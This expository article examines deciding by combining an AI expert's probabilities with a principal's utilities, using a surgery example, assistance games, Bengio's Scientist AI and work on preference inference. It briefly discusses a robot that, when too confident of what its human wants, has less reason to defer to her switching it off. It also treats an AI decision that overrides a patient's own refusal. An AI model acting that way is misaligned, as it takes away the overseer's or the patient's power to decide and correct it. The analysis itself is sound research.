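# Combining an expert agent's probabilities with a principal's utilities

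## Dividing a decision between one party's beliefs and another's values

Combining an expert's probabilities with a principal's utilities is a way to decide on behalf of someone who knows less about the facts than her adviser but keeps authority over what is worth wanting. The *principal* is the person or group whom the decision serves and whose values should guide it. The *expert* is the agent, now often an AI system, that supplies the probabilities. Medicine, finance and economics all have versions of the method. AI safety researchers have taken it up because it seems to let a very capable system inform a decision without having any say in its goals. Its one persistent difficulty is that the option that scores best can be one the principal would reject based on her own beliefs.

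### Acts, states and consequences

The method rests on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. An *act* is an option open to the person deciding. A *state* is one way in which the facts she is unsure about might turn out, and exactly one state is the true one. A *consequence* is what an act yields in a state. The decider attaches a probability to each state and a utility to each consequence, the utility being a number that measures how strongly she prefers it. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

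EU(a) = Σ p(s) · u(a(s)), summed over all states s,

where p(s) is the probability of state s and u(a(s)) is the utility of the consequence that *a* yields in s. The theory recommends an act for which this sum is highest.

Utilities must represent how much better one outcome is than another, as well as which is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose being dry but encumbered is worth 5 to her, getting wet 0, and walking dry and free 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep their order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. The scale's starting point and unit don't matter, because adding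 a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, never changes which act has the highest expected utility.

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences among acts, which are easier to observe. If she would rather bet on event E than on event F for the same prize, she considers E more likely. Savage laid down axioms for such preferences, including that she can compare any two acts and that her preferences are never circular. He then proved that preferences meeting the axioms determine exactly one probability function and one utility scale, apart from the choice of zero and unit. She prefers one act to another exactly when its expected utility, calculated from these, is higher.

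Savage's theorem is strong partly because it assumes a lot. The person must have preferences over acts that yield the same consequence in every state. One example, from Thoma's *Decision Theory*, is an act that brings her great happiness even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Each consequence must also be worth the same to her whichever state occurs.

Decision theorists disagree about what probabilities and utilities are, and this bears directly on whether one party's can be combined with another's. Many, including Savage, treat them only as a convenient way to represent preferences, a view Thoma calls constructivist. On this view, a person's probabilities and utilities come jointly from a single set of preferences, and it is not obvious what either means without the other. Realists hold that the numbers measure things in the person's mind, usually degrees of belief and strengths of desire.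 Combining one party's beliefs with another's desires makes much more immediate sense if the realists are right.

### The combined decision

The *combined decision* is the act with the highest expected utility, calculated from the expert's probabilities (p) and the principal's utilities (u).

Suppose an operation would cure a patient's illness if it succeeded, but she would die if it failed. She assigns a utility of 1 to recovery, 0.7 to living untreated and 0 to death. She puts the operation's chance of success at 0.6, and the AI that advises her hospital puts it at 0.9.

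| Act | If the operation would succeed | If it would fail | Expected utility at her 0.6 | Expected utility at the AI's 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate | Recovery (1) | Death (0) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Do not operate | Lives untreated (0.7) | Lives untreated (0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 |

By her own lights operating scores 0.6 against 0.7, so she refuses. The combined decision scores it 0.9 against the same 0.7, and operates.

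At a 0.7 chance of recovery, she would find the operation and her present life equally good, so 0.7 is her threshold for consent. A disagreement about the facts changes the decision only when the two estimates fall on opposite sides of that threshold. If she had put the chance at 0.75, she would still have disagreed with the AI, but she would have gone into surgery willingly.

She and the AI agree about values. The combined decision is consistent with her *ex post* preferences, the ones she would have once she knew the true state. She wants the operation if it would succeed and wants to be left alone if it would fail. But the decision overrides her *ex ante* preference, the one she holds under her own beliefs before she knows the true state, which is to refuse. The outcome of the operation would not show which of them was right, since both consider it more likely to succeed than fail.

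The conflict also depends on the patient still putting the chance below 0.7 after hearing the AI's figure of 0.9. If she had what *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) calls total trust in the expert, she would put the chance at 0.9 or higher after hearing that figure, and she would consent.

### Designs that divide the work

Clinical decision analysis is the design closest to the example. An analyst draws a tree of the possible treatments and their results, takes the probabilities from trials and patient records, asks the patient how she values each result, and computes each treatment's expected utility. AI systems increasingly supply the probabilities. The calculation normally produces a recommendation, which the patient can decline.

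Automated investment services also act on the combined decision. The client answers questions about her goals, her time horizon and the losses she could bear. The company's model supplies the expected returns and their spread, and software picks a portfolio. The software then often trades under a standing permission, without her approving each purchase. Human advisers rarely divide the decision so cleanly. Herrmann and colleagues observe that people hand investment decisions to advisers who charge fees they would rather not pay. The researchers consider this reasonable where the adviser's competence outweighs the difference in interests.

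The economist Robin Hanson has proposed running a government in a similar way, with citizens voting on values and betting on beliefs. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare. Speculators would trade on what that measure would be with and without a proposed policy, and the policy would become law if the market prices implied that it would raise welfare. The electorate would be the principal, with market prices supplying the expert's estimates.

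In an assistance game, a model from AI research, a human and a robot share one utility function, which only the human knows and the robot must learn from what she does. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes the best-known version, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then lets it proceed or switches it off. A robot that is too sure of what she wants and knows she is irrational has less reason to defer. The robot usually uses its own beliefs about the world, so its choice is a combined decision with estimated utilities. In Benavoli and colleagues' own version, the robot instead learns how the human values whole acts, and need not split that valuation into belief and taste. A robot that learned from the patient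 in this way would learn her 0.6 along with her 0.7, and would leave her untreated.

The most ambitious of these designs is "Scientist AI", which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals. It combines a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. The system could serve as a guardrail by computing the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause various harms. Human risk tolerances would then determine whether the action goes ahead.

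The current version of this division comes from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Its core is a Predictor, which estimates how probable a statement is given a prior and a fixed body of data. Training never rewards the Predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Goals come from outside the Predictor. According to *AI Safety* (2026), an external scaffold receives the assigned goal, draws up a plan and proposes actions. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in 2025 to develop the system, gives a toy example. A user asks whether a procedure would yield five grams of a deadly toxin, and the Predictor puts the chance at 55 per cent. It also estimates a 30 per cent chance that releasing this answer would lead to something the designers have marked as harmful, so the scaffold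 withholds the answer.

The values in that example are a list of harms and a threshold, and they come from the designers, not the user. The rule only roughly resembles expected utility. Bengio and colleagues compare the log-odds of harm with and without the answer (the odds are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm). On that scale, a rise from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand counts the same as a rise from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, although the second adds about nine thousand times as much expected harm.

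Scientist AI remains a research programme. The 2026 paper offers a formal safety argument for the Predictor alone, under stated assumptions. It sets requirements for the step that separates facts from people's claims in the training data, but does not provide a finished algorithm. Its guarantees cover goals that might arise inside the Predictor, but not human misuse or honest error. By mid-September 2026, Canada and Germany had committed 300 million Canadian dollars to LawZero, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. The version that would actually make combined decisions is an agent built around the Predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists such extensions as current research. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing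 its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice, and expect it to arrive too late to matter.

### Why people want the division

Dividing the inputs is appealing partly because one party has the relevant knowledge and the other has the authority to judge outcomes. The patient cannot be expected to know how often surgeons succeed with cases like hers, so the AI supplies that probability. She supplies the value of an untreated life, because the AI has no standing to decide what that life is worth to her.

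Dividing the decision this way also makes its parts easier to check. If an AI gives each of a thousand patients a 0.9 chance of a successful operation and they all have it, about nine hundred should recover, and the hospital can count how many do. The only way to check her utility of 0.7 is to ask her. When a better trial comes out, the hospital can replace the probability without changing her utilities.

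The safety argument for this separation is that a predictor with no stake in the outcome would have no motive to slant its answer. LawZero's *Research* adopts the design principle that scientific theories describe what is and do not prescribe what ought to be, so understanding "of arbitrary depth and scope" can exist without any preference about how the world unfolds. But such a predictor supplies no values. LawZero concedes that its Predictor could forecast whether an action would violate a moral principle without caring about the principle, so the system depends on someone else to supply the right values.

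### Obtaining the inputs, respecting preferences, and having the right to decide

Three separate questions can be asked of any such design, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

According to Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, a rational decision requires beliefs about the options, their possible outcomes, the probabilities of those outcomes, and their value. AI can help with all four where the relevant data exist, but data about value often do not. In a "transformative" choice, a person cannot know beforehand what the experience would be worth to her, and Villiger argues that even an AI working under ideal conditions could not tell her. If an operation would change the patient's life in ways she cannot yet imagine, the utility of 1 she assigns to recovery may be a guess that no amount of medical evidence improves. The argument does not apply to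 ordinary choices, where the probabilities and utilities may be good enough to use.

Even if the expert's probabilities and the principal's utilities are both sound, a decision that combines them may not respect all of the principal's preferences. In the operation example, the decision respects her preferences among consequences but violates her preference between acts. The problem is worse with several principals, because impossibility theorems show that no rule that combines beliefs and values separately can respect every unanimous preference.

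Whether the result *should* respect her preference depends largely on what p stands for in the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics doesn't require p to be the decider's own degree of belief. It could equally be the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. If p is her own belief, expected utility theory recommends that she refuse, and operating thwarts a rational choice. If p is what the evidence warrants, and the AI's 0.9 is the better estimate of that, then she is mistaken about how to achieve her ends, and the operation serves them better than refusing does.

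Savage's theorem cannot settle this. The combined ranking of acts follows the expected-utility formula, so it is as coherent as the patient's own, but coherence gives it no authority over her. Proof that 0.9 is correct would not be enough by itself either, since someone can be wrong about the odds and still have the right to refuse surgery. Unlike the investment client, who agreed beforehand to trades she might not have chosen, the patient has given no such permission.

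## Deciding which questions are factual and which are evaluative

The decision about the operation was easy to divide between the AI and the patient because the operation could end only in recovery or death. Most real operations can end in many ways. Before anyone supplies a probability or a utility, someone has to describe the possible outcomes so that the AI only forecasts and the patient only evaluates, and the description they choose can change which option has the highest expected utility.

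### Rewriting the outcomes

Suppose the AI gives the operation a 0.9 chance of "success". A surgeon may count it as a success if the disease is gone and the patient goes home alive, but the patient may disagree if she can no longer walk to the shops. Calling a result a success evaluates it as well as describing it, so whoever chose the definition has made that value judgment for her.

The remedy is to replace the word with results that anyone could check, whatever they hope for: whether she is alive on a stated date, how much pain she reports on a scale of 0 to 10, and how far she can walk without help. The forecast might then look like this.

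| Twelve months after surgery | AI's probability | Her utility |
|---|---|---|
| Alive, pain 3 or less, walks 500 metres unaided | 0.5 | 1 |
| Alive, pain 3 or less, cannot walk 500 metres unaided | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Dead | 0.1 | 0 |

The expected utility of operating is now 0.66, which is less than the 0.7 she gave to living untreated, so the combined decision is not to operate. The AI still gives her a 0.9 chance of surviving, and her preferences haven't changed. For another patient, who cared less about walking and valued the middle result at 0.9, the operation would have an expected utility of 0.86, and she should have it. If the AI had only forecast "success", the combined decision would have been to operate on both women.

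The patient's utilities can contain hidden forecasts in the same way. Her 0.7 for living untreated depends on what she thinks the illness will do. She might value life with a stable illness at 0.8 and life with a severe decline at 0.3, and think the illness has a 0.8 chance of staying stable. Her 0.7 is then already an expected utility (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3). If the AI puts the chance of stability at only 0.5, living untreated is worth 0.55 to her, and the operation becomes the better choice. An analyst who treated the 0.7 as purely a preference would be using her medical forecast instead of the AI's.

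People don't usually label their preferences as factual or evaluative. Bradley (2007), in *Consensus by Aggregation and Deliberation*, imagines Alice telling Bob how she ranks some restaurants. If Bob knows that she cares only about price, he can infer from her ranking which restaurants are cheap. If he admires her taste, he may adopt the ranking as his own, even though Alice has said the same thing. Distinguishing the factual from the evaluative is harder for an AI that infers utilities from what people do.

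Rewriting the forecaster's question never removes every value judgment from it. Somebody chose to ask about 500 metres, and a patient whose nearest shop is 800 metres away would have chosen a different distance. The patient should therefore help choose the measures, even though she leaves the forecasts to the AI.

### Why preferences don't reveal a unique probability

*State-dependent* utility also creates a technical obstacle that careful wording alone does not remove. Utility is state-dependent when the value of a consequence changes with the state in which the person receives it. Ten thousand pounds might be worth more to someone if she became disabled and had to adapt her home, or less if she could no longer do the things she would have spent it on. If she won't pay much for disability insurance, we can't tell from that alone whether she thinks disability is unlikely or thinks money would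 be of little use to her if it happened.

If utility depends on the state as well as the consequence, u(a(s), s) replaces u(a(s)) in the expected-utility formula. Each state then contributes p(s) · u(a(s), s) to an act's score, and only that product affects her choices. Multiplying one state's probability by any positive factor and dividing every utility in that state by the same factor leaves each product unchanged. The probabilities no longer add up to 1, but dividing them all by their total corrects this. That division scales every act's score by the same positive factor, so the ranking of acts stays the same.

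In the original version of the patient's choice, with only recovery and death, this can turn her probabilities into the AI's. She gave the operation a 0.6 chance of succeeding and a 0.4 chance of failing. Multiplying the 0.6 by six gives 3.6 and 0.4, and dividing both by their total, 4, gives the AI's probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Dividing her utilities by six in the state where the operation would succeed compensates for the change.

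| | She doubts the operation | She agrees with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it would succeed | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Recovery, if it would succeed | 1 | 0.167 |
| Living untreated, if it would succeed | 0.7 | 0.117 |
| Living untreated, if it would fail | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Death, if it would fail | 0 | 0 |
| Expected utility of operating | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| Expected utility of not operating | 0.7 | 0.175 |

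The woman refuses in both columns, and both imply the same choices among all other acts with these consequences. In the left-hand column she disagrees with the AI about the facts, while in the right-hand column she accepts its forecast completely, but differences between outcomes matter six times as much to her if the operation would fail.

This is a serious problem for a combined decision, because an analyst who knew only what she would choose could defend either decision. With the AI's probability of 0.9, operating has the higher expected utility under the left-hand utilities (0.9 to 0.7) but the lower under the right-hand utilities (0.15 to 0.175).

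The right-hand column is probably wrong for this patient, but Savage's axioms don't exclude it. They constrain how she ranks consequences within each state, and that ranking is the same in both columns. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, Savage's assumption that a consequence is worth the same in every state does not follow from the axioms, and no one can tell from choices whether it holds. Without that assumption, infinitely many probability distributions fit the same preferences.

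*State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) illustrates the point with two currencies. Suppose a dollar will buy either 100 or 200 yen tomorrow. A fixed sum in dollars and a fixed sum in yen cannot both keep their value across the two states, so an analyst has to choose which currency to treat as constant in value. If a trader's small bets imply even odds when dollars are the constant, the same bets imply a two-thirds chance of the 100-yen rate when yen are the constant, even though she hasn't changed her mind about the exchange rate.

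### What extra information helps

The missing information is how much a consequence in one state is worth compared with a consequence in another. Several theorists have tried to get it by asking about imaginary situations. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, supplement a person's actual preferences with those she would have if the states had some hypothetical set of probabilities. They require the two sets of preferences to be consistent, and derive her probabilities and utilities together.

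The useful question for the patient would be, "If you were certain that the chance of success was 0.9, would you have the operation?" A woman with the left-hand utilities would say yes, since her threshold is 0.7, while one with the right-hand utilities would say no, since hers is about 0.93.

*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this method relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probability, so it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) began a different system that does better.

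In *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person has a second set of preferences, over lotteries whose tickets each name both a state and a prize. One ticket might read "you live untreated, and the operation would have failed". The two sets of preferences must agree within each state. Her probabilities are then unique across the states in which she cares which prize she gets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane reach a similar result with an imaginary experiment that settles both the state and the prize.

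The weakness of all these methods is that nobody can offer such a lottery. A hospital can't, for example, give a patient a one-in-three chance of living in a world where her operation would have failed. The evidence has to come from what she says she would choose, and an analyst who trusts such answers could also ask her directly how likely she thinks success is. Her stated choices may still be good enough here, because a combined decision needs only utilities that the principal can compare across states, not her own probabilities.

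A more practical fix is to include in the description of a consequence whatever makes its value depend on the state. If living untreated would feel worse to the patient once she learned that surgery would have cured her, then "living untreated, knowing that surgery would have cured her" should be a separate consequence with its own utility. But Savage's theorem requires acts that yield the same consequence in every state, and no act could yield this consequence in a state where surgery would have failed. The more completely an analyst describes the consequences, the less the theorem applies to them. The same freedom to trade probability against utility also complicates Mongin's paradox of the Bayesian experts, which concerns groups.

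### Inductive risk

So far the problems have come mostly from the principal's utilities. Philosophers of science have long debated whether the expert's probabilities can ever be free of values. The debate centers on *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the classic argument that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

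Expected utility theory makes his point exact. Let L be the loss from accepting a false hypothesis, K the loss from rejecting a true one, and p the probability that the hypothesis is true. Accepting is better when (1 − p) · L is less than p · K, or equivalently when p is greater than L / (L + K). This threshold depends on L and K, which no amount of laboratory evidence can supply. The threshold is 0.999 if releasing a toxic drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, and 0.8 if shipping bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones.

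Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted the reasoning but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is free from active polio virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to children and a vet to pet monkeys, and a probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children. If the scientist makes a single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis, it will be wrong for either the doctor or the vet. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. If she reports the probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each apply their own utilities.

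The expert in the combined decision plays the role of Jeffrey's scientist, so the design depends on something like Jeffrey's claim that a scientist can report probabilities without making value judgements. Rudner had already argued that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, and that this acceptance requires a value judgement too. Jeffrey answered that a scientist should not accept that hypothesis either. He seems right, since someone can be 90 per cent confident of rain without first having established that 90 per cent is correct.

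But Jeffrey conceded that his view presupposes a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines a probability. He also noted that in Rudolf Carnap's theory someone must first choose the function that assigns probabilities based on evidence, and that Carnap called this choice a practical decision. Later critics have focused heavily on that concession.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists risk error long before they have a hypothesis to report on. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists have classified the study's liver slides at least three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In 1990, seven pathologists assembled by a contractor at the paper industry's request could not agree, so they settled the classifications by majority vote. Their count made dioxin look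 less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its regulation of dioxin.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will miss some cancers and expose the public to more dioxin, while one who calls them all malignant will raise false alarms that cost industry money. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would normally help, but here the livers of the heavily dosed rats showed visible signs of poisoning.

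The next step was to choose a model. Dioxin might be harmless below some threshold dose, or the risk might shrink with the dose but never disappear. With about fifty rats at each dose, the study could not detect a 1 per cent increase in cancer at the lowest dose, so it couldn't show which model was right. Douglas concludes that scientists have to weigh the consequences of error when they make such choices, because the officials who use the results never see the choices.

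A defender of Jeffrey can answer much of this. The pathologist could give each slide a probability of being malignant, the modeller could give each model a probability of being right, and both could carry the uncertainty through to the final figure. Douglas shows that scientists often don't do this, but not that it is impossible.

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that separating factual questions from evaluative ones is sometimes impossible in practice. As Parker describes his argument in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, climate scientists derive probabilities from large simulation models that other people built over decades. The builders often had no decisive scientific reason to represent a process one way rather than another, so their views about which predictions mattered most may have decided the choice. No one can now work out how each of those choices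 affected the result, so no one can correct for them.

Parker accepts part of this but thinks Winsberg exaggerates. Builders also choose a method because they already have the code or because they know that process best, and neither reason involves social values. She also states more carefully what Jeffrey's side has to defend, which is that values may influence which evidence people collect but should not influence how they judge its bearing on a hypothesis. That standard is reasonable for an AI forecaster too.

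### What an AI forecaster still decides

An AI can follow Jeffrey's advice more closely than most scientists do. It can give a probability for every claim without declaring any hypothesis true, so it doesn't need a threshold for acceptance, provided that it doesn't treat a 95 per cent likely diagnosis as certain partway through a calculation. Most of the other choices still have to be made, although the developers often make them before the system sees any patients.

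An AI learns its categories from its training data. If the pathologists who labelled the slides called borderline growths benign, an AI that predicts their labels perfectly will still understate the risk of cancer. Its developers could have several pathologists label each slide, record how they disagree, and check a sample of the labels against what later happened to the patients.

The training objective can put values directly into the probabilities. Developers sometimes want a system to treat a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, so they count every cancer case ten times when they score its answers. Under the usual logarithmic score, the best output for a patient whose true risk is 10 per cent is then about 53 per cent. This comes from multiplying 0.1 by ten, leaving 0.9 unchanged and renormalising, as in the table of the patient's preferences. If a hospital then combines the 53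 per cent with the patient's own utilities, it counts the harm of a missed cancer twice. The simple solution is to train the forecaster without the weights and account for that harm only in her utilities.

Value judgments are harder to remove from the choice of a model or prior. Threshold and no-threshold models of dioxin can both fit the data yet disagree about low doses, and an AI must weigh them somehow. It can report what each model implies alongside its overall estimate, so the principal can see whether her decision depends on the weighting.

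The AI, or whoever runs it, must also decide when to stop looking for evidence. Whether another scan is worthwhile depends on how much the possible outcomes matter to the patient. If the chance of success is 0.9 and her threshold is 0.7, a scan can help her decide only if some result would bring the chance below 0.7. It is cleanest to list "scan first, then decide" among the acts, include its cost and delay among the consequences, and score it with her utilities like any other option.

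Finally, someone has to choose what to ask and how to report the answer. If nobody lists radiotherapy as a treatment, even perfect probabilities for surgery won't show that radiotherapy was the better option. If a hospital display shows only "low", "medium" and "high" risk, the system has to decide where to draw the lines between them, which is Rudner's problem again. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele relaxes Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must report their results, and still argues that those who advise governments cannot avoid value judgements, for deep-seated practical reasons. An AI that can give every user the full distribution is under less pressure to make such judgements, but only if its users can understand it.

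### A test for a well-divided question

A question is suitable for the forecaster if people who want opposite things would agree on the answer once they had the full record. A dioxin manufacturer and someone who lives downstream could agree on whether a patient was alive on 1 March, but they might never agree on whether a level of pollution was "safe". The answer should also stay the same when only the stakes change. To test this, developers can give the AI the same evidence but tell it that a mistake would be ten times as harmful. If its probability changes, the AI is weighing the stakes, which is the principal's job. This test can miss values that entered earlier, through labels or training weights, so the developers have to look for those separately.

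An outcome is suitable for the principal to value if learning more facts would not change its value to her. "Living untreated" fails this test because learning how the illness will progress would change its value. An outcome also fails if she would value it differently after learning that the operation would have worked. When an outcome fails, the analyst should split it or add the missing fact to its description, then ask her again.

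No outcome passes the test perfectly, so the splitting should stop once it could no longer change the decision. In the twelve-month version of the patient's choice, with the AI's forecast for the untreated illness, operating has an expected utility of 0.66, compared with 0.55 for not operating. If learning more about life with limited walking could lower its utility from 0.4 to 0.3 at worst, operating would still be better, at 0.62, and no further splitting would be needed. If that utility could fall to 0.1, the expected utility of operating could drop to 0.54, just below the alternative, and the patient should find out what that life involves before anyone decides.

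## Learning the principal's utilities without mistaking beliefs for tastes

Once the outcomes are well described, an analyst can ask the patient how much she values each one, or an AI can infer this from her past choices. Past choices are easy to collect, but any choice she made under uncertainty depended on her forecasts as well as her values.

### The standard gamble

The classic way to elicit a patient's utilities is the *standard gamble*. In a simple case, the possible outcomes are recovery, death and living untreated, and everyone knows how the untreated illness will progress. The analyst sets the utility of recovery at 1 and death at 0, then asks the patient to choose between living untreated for certain and a hypothetical treatment that will cure her with a stated probability and otherwise kill her at once. The analyst varies that probability until she has no preference between the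 two.

| Stated chance of recovery | Her choice |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Take the treatment |
| 0.50 | Live untreated |
| 0.80 | Take the treatment |
| 0.60 | Live untreated |
| 0.70 | Cannot choose |

When the probability of recovery is 0.7, the treatment has an expected utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. She finds living untreated equally good, so its utility must also be 0.7. The analyst can find her utility for any other outcome between recovery and death in the same way.

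Her medical forecasts don't affect her answer because the question supplies the only probability she needs. She thinks her real operation has a 0.6 chance of success, but a woman with the same values who put the chance at 0.9 would also stop at 0.7. If the analyst had asked whether they wanted surgery, the two women would have given different answers.

This works only if the patient accepts the stated probability. If she privately subtracts 0.1 from any probability a doctor gives her, she will be indifferent when the analyst says 0.8, and the analyst will record a utility of 0.8 instead of 0.7. Asking about an imaginary treatment is therefore safer than asking about her own operation, because she already has an opinion about the operation's chances.

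The standard gamble also has several known biases. One is that people tend to give extra weight to its certain option. To test for this, the analyst can divide all the chances by four, so that the patient chooses between a 0.25 chance of living untreated and a 0.175 chance of recovery, with death otherwise. Expected utility theory implies that she should still be indifferent, but many people switch to the option with the better prize. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) lists this pattern, called the common ratio effect, among the routinely observed violations of the theory. If the patient switches too, her second answer implies a value below 0.7 for living untreated. Some theorists regard the pattern as a legitimate attitude to risk, but an analyst who uses the first answer in an expected-utility calculation will recommend surgery less often than one who uses the second.

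Loss aversion has an effect in the same direction. The patient is living untreated now, so taking the gamble means risking something she already has, and people usually weigh losses more heavily than gains. The opening offer also matters. Someone who starts at 0.95 and works down often stops at a higher figure than someone who starts low, so the analyst in the table alternated between high and low chances. People with mild conditions may refuse any risk of death, which gives every mild condition a value of 1. Replacing death with a less terrible outcome helps, but the analyst must then value that outcome in a further gamble, so the errors from both gambles accumulate.

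Another common method, the time trade-off, avoids probabilities. The patient says how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with her illness, and an answer of seven gives a utility of 0.7. That figure is right only if every year matters equally to her. An analyst who gets 0.7 from one method and 0.85 from the other should check whether the difference would change the decision before relying on either.

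### What an AI learns from a refusal

Now suppose nobody interviewed the patient, and the AI knows only that she refused the operation. It puts the chance of success at 0.9 and assumes that she does too. A patient who believed that would refuse only if she valued living untreated above 0.9, so the AI records her value as 0.95. Later, a second treatment becomes available, with a 0.85 chance of the same recovery and a 0.15 chance of death. The AI compares 0.85 with 0.95 and withholds the treatment. But her true value is 0.7, so the treatment would have raised her expected utility by 0.15, and she would have accepted it if she had believed the 0.85 figure.

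Her refusal revealed much less. She gave the operation a probability q = 0.6 of success, so refusing shows only that living untreated is worth more than 0.6 to her. An AI that substitutes its own probability, p, overstates this lower bound by p − q. The reason for consulting the AI is that it knows more than she does, but the more it knows that she doesn't, the larger this error can be.

The mistake can be more dangerous in the other direction. A man might accept an operation because he thinks it has a 0.8 chance of success, while the AI puts the chance at 0.3. If the AI assumes that he shares its forecast, it will conclude that he values living untreated below 0.3. It might then choose a treatment with a 0.5 chance of killing him, although he values living untreated at 0.7.

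Withholding a treatment also prevents the AI from getting the evidence that would correct its mistake. The woman never gets to accept the second treatment, so nothing in the AI's records conflicts with its figure of 0.95.

Many learning systems allow for human error, but usually only if it is random. In a common model, the probability that someone chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that this model fails when people repeat the same kind of mistake, as the patient does when she doubts surgery. Suppose the model multiplies expected utilities by ten before taking exponentials, and assumes she believes the 0.9 probability. It then predicts that she would refuse about 12 per cent of the time if she valued living untreated at 0.7, and about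 62 per cent of the time if she valued it at 0.95. One refusal therefore favours 0.95 over 0.7 by about five to one. Three refusals of similar operations favour it by about 140 to one, so the AI becomes more confident of the wrong answer.

### Why more observation does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the difficulty remains even if an AI can predict everything a person would do. They describe a person as a *reward function*, which represents what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality and biases, and in the patient's case it would contain her mistaken forecast. An AI observes only the behaviour that the two produce together.

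Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is trivial, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour. For example, four different explanations fit the patient's refusal.

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Recovery 1, living untreated 0.7, death 0 | Maximises expected utility, giving the operation a 0.6 chance |
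| Recovery 1, living untreated 0.95, death 0 | Maximises expected utility, giving the operation a 0.9 chance |
| Nothing in particular | Refuses whatever the stakes |
| Death above all, and recovery least | Always picks the option she likes less |

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the usual scientific preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the last two rows, though anyone would dismiss them as absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and one like "she refuses whatever the stakes" contains almost nothing else. A realistic account of her aims and biases is longer. Reversing both the reward function and the planner, as in the last row, adds almost nothing to the program, so the account in which she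 wants the opposite of what she really wants is about as simple as the true one.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because a program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is the shortest. But nobody has a principled way to choose such a language without already knowing which explanation is true.

An AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about a person's goals or reasoning that observation alone cannot supply. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Assuming that the patient would rather recover than die rules out the last row of the table, but it does not distinguish between the first and second rows, which differ on the second treatment.

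### Evidence from outside the choice

*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives an everyday example of the same ambiguity. Ben takes a can of anchovies from a supermarket shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Bayesian theory of mind, a method developed by the psychologists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, assigns probabilities to combinations of beliefs and values and updates them on new evidence. An AI that already knows Ben hates anchovies can infer that he probably picked up the wrong can.

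The method is still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because its prior probabilities serve as normative assumptions. But it does show where useful evidence could come from. Suppose the AI considers the first two rows of the table equally likely. The patient would refuse in both cases, so her refusal leaves them equally likely. The simplest evidence that could distinguish them is her answer to the question "How likely do you think the operation is to succeed?"

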